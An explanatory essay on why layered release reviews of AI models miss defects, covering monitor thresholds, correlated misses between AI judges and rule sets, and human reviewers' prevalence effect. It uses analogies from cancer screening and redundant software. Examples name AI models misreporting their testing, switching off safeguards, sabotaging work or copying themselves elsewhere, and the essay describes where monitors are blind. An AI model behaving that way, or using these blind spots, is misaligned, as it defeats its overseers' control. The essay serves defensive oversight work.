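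Sometimes a stage correctly flags a case but gives the wrong explanation. In the breast-screening study, the arbitrators overruled the AI tool on 93 women who had cancer. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of them, and the tool had marked the wrong place in 36 of those. An arbitrator who examined the marked spot could correctly have found nothing there. This explains only some of the missed cancers, since the tool had marked the cancer and nothing else in 24 other women.

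Gaps between teams produce a different kind of miss, in which nobody misjudges a defect. Security reviewers may leave misleading reports to the alignment team, while the alignment team assumes that security handles any transcript containing a password. Neither team then checks misleading reports that contain passwords. OpenAI says that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and that alignment and system-level controls become increasingly important in deployment. This division of labour is sensible, provided the people who approve a model for deployment know which defects the training checks left to them.

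The AI judges in Yang's study could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a person, so Yang had to decide whether a referral counts as a catch. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions that it should have blocked. Groups of three judges that included this one missed 5 of the 560 if referrals count as catches, and between 19 and 25 if they don't. The choice also reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right count depends on whether a person is there to deal with referrals, and Yang had no data on that.

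A severity cut-off can discard many small signs of one large problem. Suppose a model slightly exaggerates how thoroughly it tested its work in 50 of 10,000 transcripts, and its successor does so in 200. The monitor rates each case 2 out of 10 for severity, so staff, who see only cases rated 5 or higher, see none from either model. The fourfold rise deserved their attention even though no single case did, since chance alone would rarely move a count of 50 by more than about 15. Collecting more transcripts wouldn't reveal the rise, because the cut-off would remove those cases too, so someone has to count the cases before applying it.

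Averaging results across all tasks can similarly hide a defect. If 50 of 10,000 test tasks are long autonomous sessions, and the model switches off a safeguard in 15 of them, the defect appears in 30% of long sessions but lowers the overall pass rate by only 0.15 points. A small improvement on ordinary tasks would hide that drop. The committee could then see a higher pass rate than the previous model's and approve a release that makes the model available for long autonomous sessions.

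### How a shortage of reviewers raises the threshold

Many monitors score each transcript, and staff read the ones that score above a threshold. When more transcripts are flagged than staff can read, someone has to raise the threshold or leave some flagged transcripts unread. Bowel cancer screening works the same way. A laboratory measures haemoglobin, a blood protein, in a stool sample, and people whose level is above a cut-off have a colonoscopy, which needs a specialist and an available appointment.

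*Evidence-Based Selection on the Appropriate FIT Cut-Off Point in CRC Screening Programs* (Aznar-Gimeno, Carrera-Lasfuentes and colleagues, 2021) calculated what would happen in the Spanish region of Aragón if the pandemic left too few colonoscopy appointments. It compared raising the test's cut-off with keeping it and turning people away at random. At the usual cut-off of 20 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram, the programme needed 6,606 colonoscopies for every 100,000 people it invited.

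| Colonoscopies available | Cut-off needed (µg/g) | Cancers missed with higher cut-off | Cancers missed by random omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25 | 9 | 34 |
| 80% | 32 | 21 | 67 |
| 70% | 40 | 29 | 101 |
| 60% | 51 | 36 | 135 |

The higher cut-off reduces colonoscopies by 40%, but misses about 11% of the cancers that the programme would otherwise find and 39% of the low-risk growths. Cancers tend to bleed more, so the people it excludes are mostly those who would benefit least from a colonoscopy. A developer can expect the same benefit from a higher threshold only if its monitor gives the worst defects the highest scores. Careful sabotage by a model might score lower than clumsy cheating, in which case raising the threshold would discard the sabotage first.

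These losses add to the cancers already below 20 µg/g, which the Aragón figures leave out. *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT) by cutoffs* compares the cut-offs that screening programmes around the world use. It estimates that the lowest, 8.5 µg/g, finds 98.1% of cancers and requires 17,598 colonoscopies per 100,000 people screened, while the highest, 120 µg/g, finds 55.6% and requires 2,636. England used the 120 µg/g cut-off at the time of *Faecal immunochemical testing in bowel cancer screening*, which puts sensitivity at 47.8% for that cut-off and 82.2% for 20 µg/g. The same test therefore misses more cancers when the cut-off is higher. Likewise, a monitor's published recall applies to one threshold and no longer holds if staff raise the threshold in a busy week.

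How a system handles unread flags matters at least as much. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) describes a simulated security centre whose automated layers together detect 98.4% of attacks. Analysts correctly confirm 90% of the real attacks they review, and the system acts automatically on every alert they don't review. The centre stopped 97.1% of attacks when analysts reviewed 12% of alerts, but only 88.5% when they reviewed all of them, though the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6% to 0.7%.

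The simulation uses invented parameters and assumes independent layers, and its result depends entirely on what happens to unread alerts by default. If they expired, the same analysts at 12% capacity would stop about 11% of attacks, and every extra hour of review would help. OpenAI requires staff to pause an activity when they can't clear a serious alert within 30 minutes, which is closer to the simulated default, at least for likely violations of critical security boundaries.

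### When different criteria help

Medical researchers call a confirmation chain serial testing and the any-flag rule parallel testing. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) calculates the results of both for the same pair of COVID-19 tests, a rapid test that finds 70% of infections and a laboratory PCR test that finds 90%. The calculation covers 100,000 people, of whom 20,000 are infected, and assumes that the tests err independently.

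| | PCR for people with a positive rapid test | PCR for people with a negative rapid test |
|---|---|---|
| Infections found | 12,600 | 19,400 |
| Infections missed | 7,400 | 600 |
| False alarms | 48 | 3,952 |
| PCR tests needed | 16,400 | 83,600 |

Retesting the negatives gives the same results as giving everyone both tests, so in an any-flag review, later stages can skip transcripts that have already been flagged. This saves little reading when few transcripts are flagged. False alarms matter more when defects are rare. If only 50 of the 100,000 people are infected, retesting negatives finds 48 of them instead of 32 but produces 4,938 false alarms instead of 60.

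If the two tests are not independent, the covariance that adds to joint misses under the any-flag rule also adds to the recall of a chain. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a bowel disease in sheep, gives

serial recall = r₁r₂ + Cov,

where r₁ and r₂ are the recalls of the two tests when each runs on everything, and Cov is the covariance between their results on real cases. The same term lowers the parallel recall by an equal amount.

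Suppose staff apply their question about severe harm to all 1,000 defective transcripts. As before, they flag 20% of the cheating, 80% of the overstepping and 50% of the misleading reports, and within each kind this doesn't depend on what the monitor flagged. Working alone, they would find 410 defects. The monitor and the staff both miss 48 cases of cheating, 24 of overstepping and 35 misleading reports, 107 in all, so the any-flag rule finds 893. The covariance is about −4 points, because staff find little of the cheating that the monitor is good at finding. This difference in criteria lowers the chain's recall from 30.75%, the product of the two recalls, to 26.7%, but raises the parallel recall from 85.25% to 89.3%.

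The figure of 893 depends on the assumption about staff. If staff recognised only obvious harms, and the monitor had already flagged all of those, they would catch nothing new and the any-flag rule would miss 25%.

In the opposite case, the second check repeats the first. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed patients who took the stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test found nine of the ten cancers, and the repeat found eight of the same nine and missed the tenth again. Acting on a positive result from either test would still have found nine cancers, but would have raised the number of false alarms from 129 to 177 among 1,299 healthy patients. Acting only when both were positive would have missed one more cancer and cut the false alarms to 63. Ten cancers are too few for a firm estimate, but the direction of the result makes sense. It is best to use a repeated check to confirm flags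 and to run a check with different criteria on the whole set.

The choice between chained and parallel review should also depend on how much harm a miss could do. According to Ohio State University's *Diagnostic Testing in Parallel*, a teaching page for vets, parallel testing in effect makes an animal "prove" that it is healthy, and is useful when missing a disease has serious consequences. By the same reasoning, a developer might accept a chain of reviews for minor rule-breaking but still want two independent readings of anything that could involve a sandbox escape.

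### What the remedies cost

Comparing remedies requires adding sound transcripts to the example. There are 99,000 of them, and the monitor wrongly flags 5%. Staff take six minutes to read a transcript and wrongly find severe harm in 2% of the sound ones they read. These figures are also invented.

| Arrangement | Defects found | False alarms | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 267 | 99 | 570 |
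| Chain with a reason for every dismissal | 675 | 495 | 659 |
| Original chain plus a random 5% of unflagged transcripts | 274 | 193 | 1,042 |
| Staff apply their question to everything, any-flag rule | 893 | 6,831 | 10,000 |

To record a reason for dismissing a flag, staff must choose between "no rule broken" and "rule broken, but not severe". The table is based on three assumptions: this takes an extra minute per dismissal, staff recognise 90% of the real breaches among the monitor's flags, and they wrongly see a breach in 10% of the sound transcripts it flags. Everything they mark as a breach counts as a finding, even if nobody acts on it at once. Finding each additional defect takes about 13 minutes, and most of the extra false alarms are log entries that don't need to stop any work. Recording reasons can't recover the 250 defects that the monitor never flagged.

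The reasons also let reviewers check the dismissed flags later, where a second look is most likely to find a defect. In the original chain, about 9% of dismissed flags are real defects, while 0.27% of unflagged transcripts contain one. Breast screening shows the same tendency. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that the odds of a later cancer were higher for mammograms that one reader flagged and a consensus meeting dismissed than for those that both readers cleared.

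Sending a random share of unflagged items to the next stage is a poor way to find defects. In the example, it adds only seven, at 66 hours each. It is more useful for estimating how many defects remain. Since staff found seven in a 5% sample, they would probably flag roughly 140 if they read all the unflagged transcripts. This estimate is below the actual total of 250 because staff look only for severe harm. To estimate the full total, they would need to apply the monitor's criterion to the sample as well as their own.

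NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI first monitors activity with activation probes, and also sends a random 5% of what they pass as clean to the next stage. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to an AI reviewer, so the probes can't screen out any of that activity before the reviewer sees it.

Applying the second criterion to everything finds the most defects, but it takes about 15 reviewer hours for each defect it finds beyond those the original chain caught. Few developers could spare that much staff time, but a program could do much of the reading. As a rough guide to the cost of wide automated monitoring, Help Net Security reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's system added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. The 6,831 false alarms would remain a problem. Staff could sort them in about 770 hours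 by reading only what either check had flagged, as long as they judged each item by the question used to flag it.

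## Experiments on whether automated checks fail together

Researchers can test whether two checks miss the same defects by running both on items with known answers and counting how often they are both wrong on the same item. The first large experiment of this kind used programs written by students. Later ones used AI-written programs, and AI models that judge whether an action is safe.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

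*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) statistically tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

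Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The programs then ran on the same million random inputs. On each input, a program produced 241 results, and any difference from a trusted reference program's results counted as a failure.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If programs with those failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, which is 100 standard deviations above the expected number. Failures of three or more programs at once are even harder to explain by chance. Based on the published failure counts, independence would produce less than one such input. There were 704, including two on which eight programs failed.

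About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking the angle between them, but forgot that two different angles qualify. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and all 37 were among the 231. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed turned up at both universities, so they didn't come from one school's teaching.

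The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied and said that redundancy might still work.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent the method of running several versions of a program, blamed the result on casual development. Avizienis (1990) wrote in *Software Fault Tolerance* that teams should work under diversity requirements, communication protocols and isolation rules. He and his former students also said that the programming problem was too small and the testing inadequate, and that identical faults had been rare in their own experiment at UCLA.

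In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, as many of theirs did. The UCLA group had published no analysis of joint failures. Its specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Programs in an earlier UCLA experiment had failed 27% of the time, compared with 0.07% for Knight and Leveson's, although the two conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually hard.

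They also pointed to a replication, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, wrote 20 programs, ran them on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The critics could still have been right that stricter methods reduce shared failures, but nobody had run the controlled comparison that would show it.

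### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, underlying model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests and ran on a million inputs. More than half of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

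Most of the failing programs made the same geometry mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them, which can be a different circle. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages, and many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues then let every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while no group failed on more than 419. These figures are consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs. A group with one of those programs would outvote it, but a group with two or three would get all 419 wrong. Voting therefore removed the errors unique to one program but not the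 shared one.

On that reading, about 31% of the groups fail on the 419 inputs. Under the any-flag rule, where a group raises an alarm whenever its programs disagree, only the groups drawn entirely from the 18 programs would have missed them, or about 5%. That rule would also have raised an alarm each time a single program went wrong. Ron and colleagues consider their results the strongest evidence so far that redundancy with coding agents is useful, but they used a single specification, and each combination produced only one program.

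### How much of the possible gain a vote captures

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers removed problems beforehand that were too easy or too hard to be informative, and they discarded the 41% of solutions that failed three basic tests.

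Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.91 for a vote of five, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. A vote of three achieved 43% of the corresponding gain, while a vote of five programs from the same model achieved only 24%.

Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt barely helped. The choice of models mattered most. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least similar failures, captured 69% of the possible gain in votes of five. But the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98, so a developer could have done better by finding the best single model.

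Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Nogueira and colleagues scored each pair of programs by how many standard deviations its shared failures exceeded the number expected by chance. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. These scores exaggerate the difference because they grow with the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. The scores convert to correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77.

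Test results can also hide a common cause of failure. The researchers read roughly 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, most of which came from the same error in reasoning. A different set of tests might have made these programs look much more alike.

The 44% figure shouldn't be applied directly to monitors. It describes majority votes, which handle shared failures differently from the any-flag rule. Its baseline also assumes all tests in a problem are equally hard, so ordinary variation in difficulty counts as dependence. The study left out the largest frontier models, and contest problems have clearer right answers than most questions about a model's behaviour.

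### Shared mistakes between developers' models

An AI monitor makes judgements, so studies of models' mistakes in answering questions may be more relevant than studies of their code. In 2025, Goel and colleagues introduced a measure of how often two models make the same mistakes, adjusted for chance. This adjustment is needed because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, even if they never get the same question wrong. According to the summary of the results in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Goel and colleagues argue that this weakens the case for using models to oversee other models.

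Yang cites related findings that models with more errors in common are worse at overseeing one another, and that models from different developers usually give the same answer when both are wrong. For comparison, two random wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. A monitor that can only flag or not flag has just one way to miss a defect, so any two monitors that miss it give the same wrong answer. The important figure for a review is how often both are wrong, which the rate of agreement among errors doesn't measure.

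The evidence on capability is also mixed. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, perhaps because stronger models avoid the simple errors that weaker ones share. The two studies used different tasks, and it is unclear which pattern would hold for monitors.

Ghanem proposes a test for a model that checks the work of a related model. The test divides the checker's miss rate on the related model's own flaws by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. A checker that misses 30% of the related model's flaws and 20% of the planted ones would have a ratio of 1.5, which suggests that the two models share blind spots. Nobody has directly measured whether models that build, defend and test the same software fail together across all three roles.

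### Rules and AI judges reviewing the same actions

The checks in Yang's study are the closest to those in a release review. The study used 1,119 labelled actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a check should block. One check was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The other four were AI judges, three of them from the same developer.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed | Correlation (φ) |
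|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 0.43 |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | about −0.02 |

The last column gives the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no results. It is the ρ in the earlier formula for two stages, and it is zero when the misses coincide only as often as they would by chance. For two judges that each miss 10.5% of actions, it would be 1 if they missed exactly the same ones.

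The table counts an action as caught if a judge referred it to a person. Misses were significantly correlated in all six pairs of judges, whether or not referrals counted as catches, but in none of the four pairs that combined rules with a judge. Yang also tested a judge from a third developer on two of the three collections of actions. Its misses overlapped with the existing judges' misses about as much as theirs overlapped with each other's, so using judges from different developers did little to make them independent.

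A check's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to a group of judges. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses, but the pack caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions, yet it made nine catches where a group of three judges had missed the action, totaled across the four possible groups.

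The result for rules needs several qualifications. The rule set had been tuned on one of the three collections and repaired after failures on another. On the third, which covers cloud systems and other areas the rules weren't written for, it missed 53% of the actions it should have blocked. No rule-and-judge pair passed the formal test Yang had planned to check whether the misses were close enough to independent. For one pair, the data were consistent with anything from moderately negative to strongly positive dependence. Yang therefore claims only to have detected no dependence.

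Yang also tested the checks on a collection of risky commands from another research team. The rules missed 77% of the 558 commands analyzed, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. The rule-and-judge pairs were no longer close to independent, falling about halfway between independence and complete dependence. As before, pairs of judges were more dependent than rule-and-judge pairs.

No adversary adapted to the checks in these tests. Yang describes an earlier study in which an adversary did adapt, which tested seven defences against jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety training). Misses were positively correlated in every pair of defences that the researchers could measure, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75. The adversary may not have been the main cause of these correlations, because all seven defences were built around the same target model.

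### How a correlation can disappear while the misses remain

In the jailbreak study, nearly all of the correlations vanished when the researchers compared only attacks of similar difficulty. Correlations can vanish this way without any change in how many defects both checks miss, as the earlier pair of monitors shows. Each monitor misses 5% of easy defects and 80% of hard ones. Suppose 1,000 defects reach them.

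| Defects | Number | Missed by each monitor | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Hard | 200 | 160 | 128 | 128 |
| All together | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 130 |

Across all the defects, the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.56, and both monitors miss 130 defects, compared with 40 if their misses were independent. Within each row, the correlation is zero. Sorting the defects by difficulty (stratifying) therefore explains the whole excess, but it doesn't catch any more defects, so the joint miss rate is still 13%.

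Stratifying defects by difficulty helps the developer choose a remedy. If difficulty explains the joint misses, the developer needs a different kind of check. If the misses are still correlated among equally hard defects, the two monitors may share a more specific weakness that the developer could correct, such as the same misleading instruction in their prompts.

Researchers have to estimate difficulty. Yang scored each action by how many checks outside the pair being examined had missed it. Difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which checks contributed to the score and whether referrals counted as catches. Because this range was so wide, Yang concluded that the data couldn't separate difficulty from a shared weakness.

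This method is also circular if the difficulty scores come from similar AI judges. If all the judges have learned the same blind spot from similar training data, they will all miss the actions that fall into it, and those actions will be scored as hard. Stratifying by difficulty then removes the correlation that the shared training caused, so a zero correlation within each level of difficulty is weak evidence that the judges have no blind spot in common.

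### Defects that the test set leaves out

These experiments can show convincingly that two checks fail together on a fixed set of items, and Knight and Leveson's statistical evidence is very clear. But they all rely on an answer key, so they don't count failures that the key misses. If all 27 of Knight and Leveson's programs and the reference program had shared a fault, every output would have matched and the experiment would have recorded no failure. Knight and Leveson pointed out that counting such failures could only strengthen their conclusion that programs fail together. For a developer who wants to show that checks rarely fail together, uncounted shared failures weaken the conclusion, because they make the checks look better than they are.

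Because of how researchers chose the items, neither Yang's third collection nor the problem set used by Nogueira and colleagues is a random sample of the defects a new model will have. For Yang's collection, a person relabelled 224 candidate actions, and Yang dropped the 31 on which the labels disagreed. This makes the answer key more trustworthy but removes ambiguous cases of the sort a reviewer might find hardest. Nogueira and colleagues removed problems that most of the models failed, for good experimental reasons.

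Small joint miss rates are hard to establish, even for the kinds of defect in a test set. On one of Yang's collections, the rules or the judge caught each of the 129 actions they should have blocked, whichever judge was used. For any one pair of rules and judge, the true joint miss rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. To show by the same method that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need roughly 3,000 known defects and no joint misses.

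Safety-critical software has the same problem in a more extreme form. American aviation rules require failures of critical aircraft systems to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than one in a billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at such low failure rates. Release reviews of AI models have less strict targets, so a few thousand seeded defects could settle a claim about a familiar type of misbehaviour. But reviewers cannot seed defects of a type that nobody has thought of, and a joint miss rate measured on other defects puts no upper limit on how often every check will miss that type.

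## Studies of human reviewers in pairs and behind automated filters

Researchers rarely have correct answers to check people's everyday work against, but in breast screening the answer often becomes known later. Some women whom radiologists clear after reading their mammograms (breast X-rays) turn out to have cancer before their next appointment. Researchers use these interval cancers to estimate how many cancers the radiologists missed. Many European programmes also have two people read every mammogram, so there are good records of how pairs of reviewers perform.

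### How much a second reader adds

In the south of the Netherlands, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's verdict, and a woman goes for further tests if either flags it. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues followed up 99,013 of these mammograms for about two years and counted 866 cancers (*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, 2018). The first reader flagged 616 and the second another 82, which cut the miss rate from 29% to 19%. The second reader also sent 530 healthy women for tests, or 6.5 for each extra cancer found, compared with 3.8 per cancer found for the first reader.

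The second reader caught only a third of the 250 cancers that the first had missed, so the two readers probably tend to miss the same cancers. Danish figures allow a direct check. In *Screening mammography*, von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018) studied 54,808 women, 578 of whom had cancer. Two readers judged each mammogram separately and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third reader if necessary. The final verdict was negative for 162 of the women with cancer. Each reader had flagged 9 of those 162, and they can't have flagged the same woman, because two flags would have made the verdict positive. That leaves 144 cancers that neither reader flagged, nearly twice the 76 expected if their misses were independent.

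| | All 578 cancers | Without 120 that probably weren't visible |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by reader 1 | 199 (34%) | 79 (17%) |
| Missed by reader 2 | 222 (38%) | 102 (22%) |
| Missed by both, if independent | 76 (13%) | 18 (4%) |
| Missed by both, actual | 144 (25%) | 24 (5%) |
| Correlation | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The right-hand column roughly corrects for cancers that no reader could have found. Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues (1989), in *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme*, reviewed the mammograms of 158 women with interval cancers and concluded that screening had missed only 26% of the cancers. Another 58% had shown no suspicious sign at the screening, and 16% didn't show up on a mammogram even at diagnosis. If the same shares hold for the Danish women, readers could have found only 42 of the 162 cancers, and the correlation between the readers almost disappears.

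The Nijmegen programme began in 1975 and used older equipment, so the corrected figures are only illustrative. But they show that a high correlation between two readers needn't mean they have the same habits or training. Most of the correlation could come from cancers with a difficulty of 1, which every reader misses. The equivalent in a release review is a defect that leaves no trace in the transcript. A third reader wouldn't find it, but a fuller record of the session might reveal it.

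The length of follow-up also affects the miss rate. An English study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, followed women for 39 months, compared with a maximum of 24 in the Danish study, and found that first readers had caught only 43.7% of cancers. The two programmes differ in other ways, but a longer follow-up includes more tumours that were tiny or absent at the screening.

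### Adding a discussion after the two readings

In the Danish study, 18 cancers that one reader had flagged were dismissed in discussion, which lowered the share of cancers found from 75% to 72%. Each reader alone found fewer (66% and 62%). The final verdicts included 1,288 false alarms, about as many as reader 2 alone and fewer than reader 1's 1,560.

English breast screening centres send cases to arbitration when the two readers disagree. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women. The first reader wanted to call back 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted to call back 6.19%. After arbitration, 4.08% were called back. The second reader alone had flagged 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers that screening found. These cancers tended to be smaller and were more often non-invasive.

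In these programmes, cases flagged by either reader went to a second stage for confirmation. This kept most of the second reader's benefit and removed the extra false alarms. In the study by Warren and colleagues, which used much the same arrangement, arbitration removed nearly all the benefit of replacing the second human reader with an AI tool. The result must therefore depend on which flags the arbitrators find convincing.

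The benefit of a second reader also depends on who that reader is. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a Dutch study of eight radiologists, double reading with a consensus discussion raised the average share of cancers found from 63.9% to 68.6%. Two breast specialists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader had found. An AI developer that assigns second readings to whoever is free may gain much less than the average improvement.

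### Two readers for research abstracts

Researchers writing a systematic review must find every relevant study on a question, and they start by reading abstracts and discarding irrelevant studies. This screening is closer to reading transcripts than mammography is, because the reader applies written criteria to text.

Gartlehner and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, ran a randomised trial on an online platform. After a training exercise, 280 participants made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, and the researchers compared these decisions with two published reviews. Single screeners missed 13.4% of the relevant studies and pairs missed 2.5%. However, pairs wrongly kept 31% of the irrelevant abstracts, compared with 21% for single screeners.

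If the screeners' misses had been independent, pairs would have missed 1.8%. They actually missed 2.5% (95% confidence interval 1.2% to 4.9%), so the screeners' misses were much closer to independent than the radiologists' were. A likely reason is that an abstract usually contains what the screener needs, so many of the misses are lapses that a second screener won't repeat. Laboratory work on visual search supports this explanation. *Errors in visual search* reports that misses are almost completely random when the target is clearly visible, but that people consistently miss some hard-to-see targets.

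Miss rates vary widely between individual screeners. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (2019) collected 23 single screenings from four earlier evaluations, leaving out screeners without experience. The median screener missed 5% of the relevant studies, with a range of 0% to 58%, according to *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*. In one evaluation, single screening missed studies that substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases.

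*Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* estimates that using one screener instead of two cuts screening time by about 60%, so dual screening takes roughly two and a half times as long.

### Why people miss more when defects are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for targets in displays that somewhat resembled airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It could matter a great deal in AI release review, where most transcripts are sound.

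In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the experiment with twenty young adults, who searched for tools among pictures of other objects. The one change was that half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays with a target | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
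| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The prevalence effect appeared again when people could not correct their answers, but it was no longer statistically significant when they could. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the target but had already pressed the wrong key. But each group had only ten people, and misses still rose from 4% to 10% with corrections allowed, so the experiment is weak evidence that corrections eliminate the effect. In later experiments with a harder baggage search, neither slowing people down nor allowing corrections eliminated it. Pressing the wrong key therefore seems to explain only part of the effect, and would explain even less of it for a reviewer who spends minutes on a transcript.

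*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes the best test on professionals. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with a known cancer and 50 normal ones to the everyday work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of women with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in one laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found in the laboratory by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six, so these cancers were visible.

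The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, and Evans and colleagues thought this was unavoidable. Radiologists would notice if half their patients suddenly had cancer, and nobody could read the thousands of normal mammograms needed for a laboratory test at realistic prevalence. They argue that motivation should have made radiologists perform better in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

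Gur and colleagues had earlier found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy in a laboratory. The two results are compatible if rarity makes readers want more evidence before flagging something but doesn't change their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue. Misses should then rise and false alarms should fall. Evans and colleagues' radiologists did have a lower false alarm rate in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

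People can also become stricter when violations are rare. In one set of experiments, people judged whether proposed scientific studies were unethical, and they counted more of the ambiguous ones as unethical when clear cases became rare. Whether rarity makes people stricter or more lenient may depend partly on whether they receive feedback on their answers. Deciding whether a model's behaviour is acceptable is a similar judgement, so reviewers won't necessarily become too lenient when unacceptable behaviour is rare.

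People are more likely to miss a target when its particular kind is rare, as well as when targets overall are rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. A review team that often sees models cheat on tests could become good at spotting cheating and still miss the one transcript in which a model copies itself to another machine.

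People miss more targets when the targets are defined broadly. In an experiment reported in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for both specific objects and anything in certain categories. When the two kinds of target were equally common, people missed 9% of the specific objects and 23% of the category members. When only a fifth of the targets were category members, they missed 5% of the specific objects and 37.5% of the category members. Staff who read transcripts for "anything concerning" are also searching for a broad category whose members are rare.

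### Remedies for the prevalence effect

Most attempts to reduce the effect have had little success. Wolfe's group tried seven methods, including slowing responses and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one improved detection of rare targets. That method inserted short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

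A developer could do something similar by planting known defects in the reviewers' queue, which would also measure the reviewers' recall. In a queue of 10,000 transcripts with 100 real defects, the developer would have to add 1,000 planted ones to raise the share of defects to 10%. Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed 19% of targets at that level when they couldn't correct themselves.

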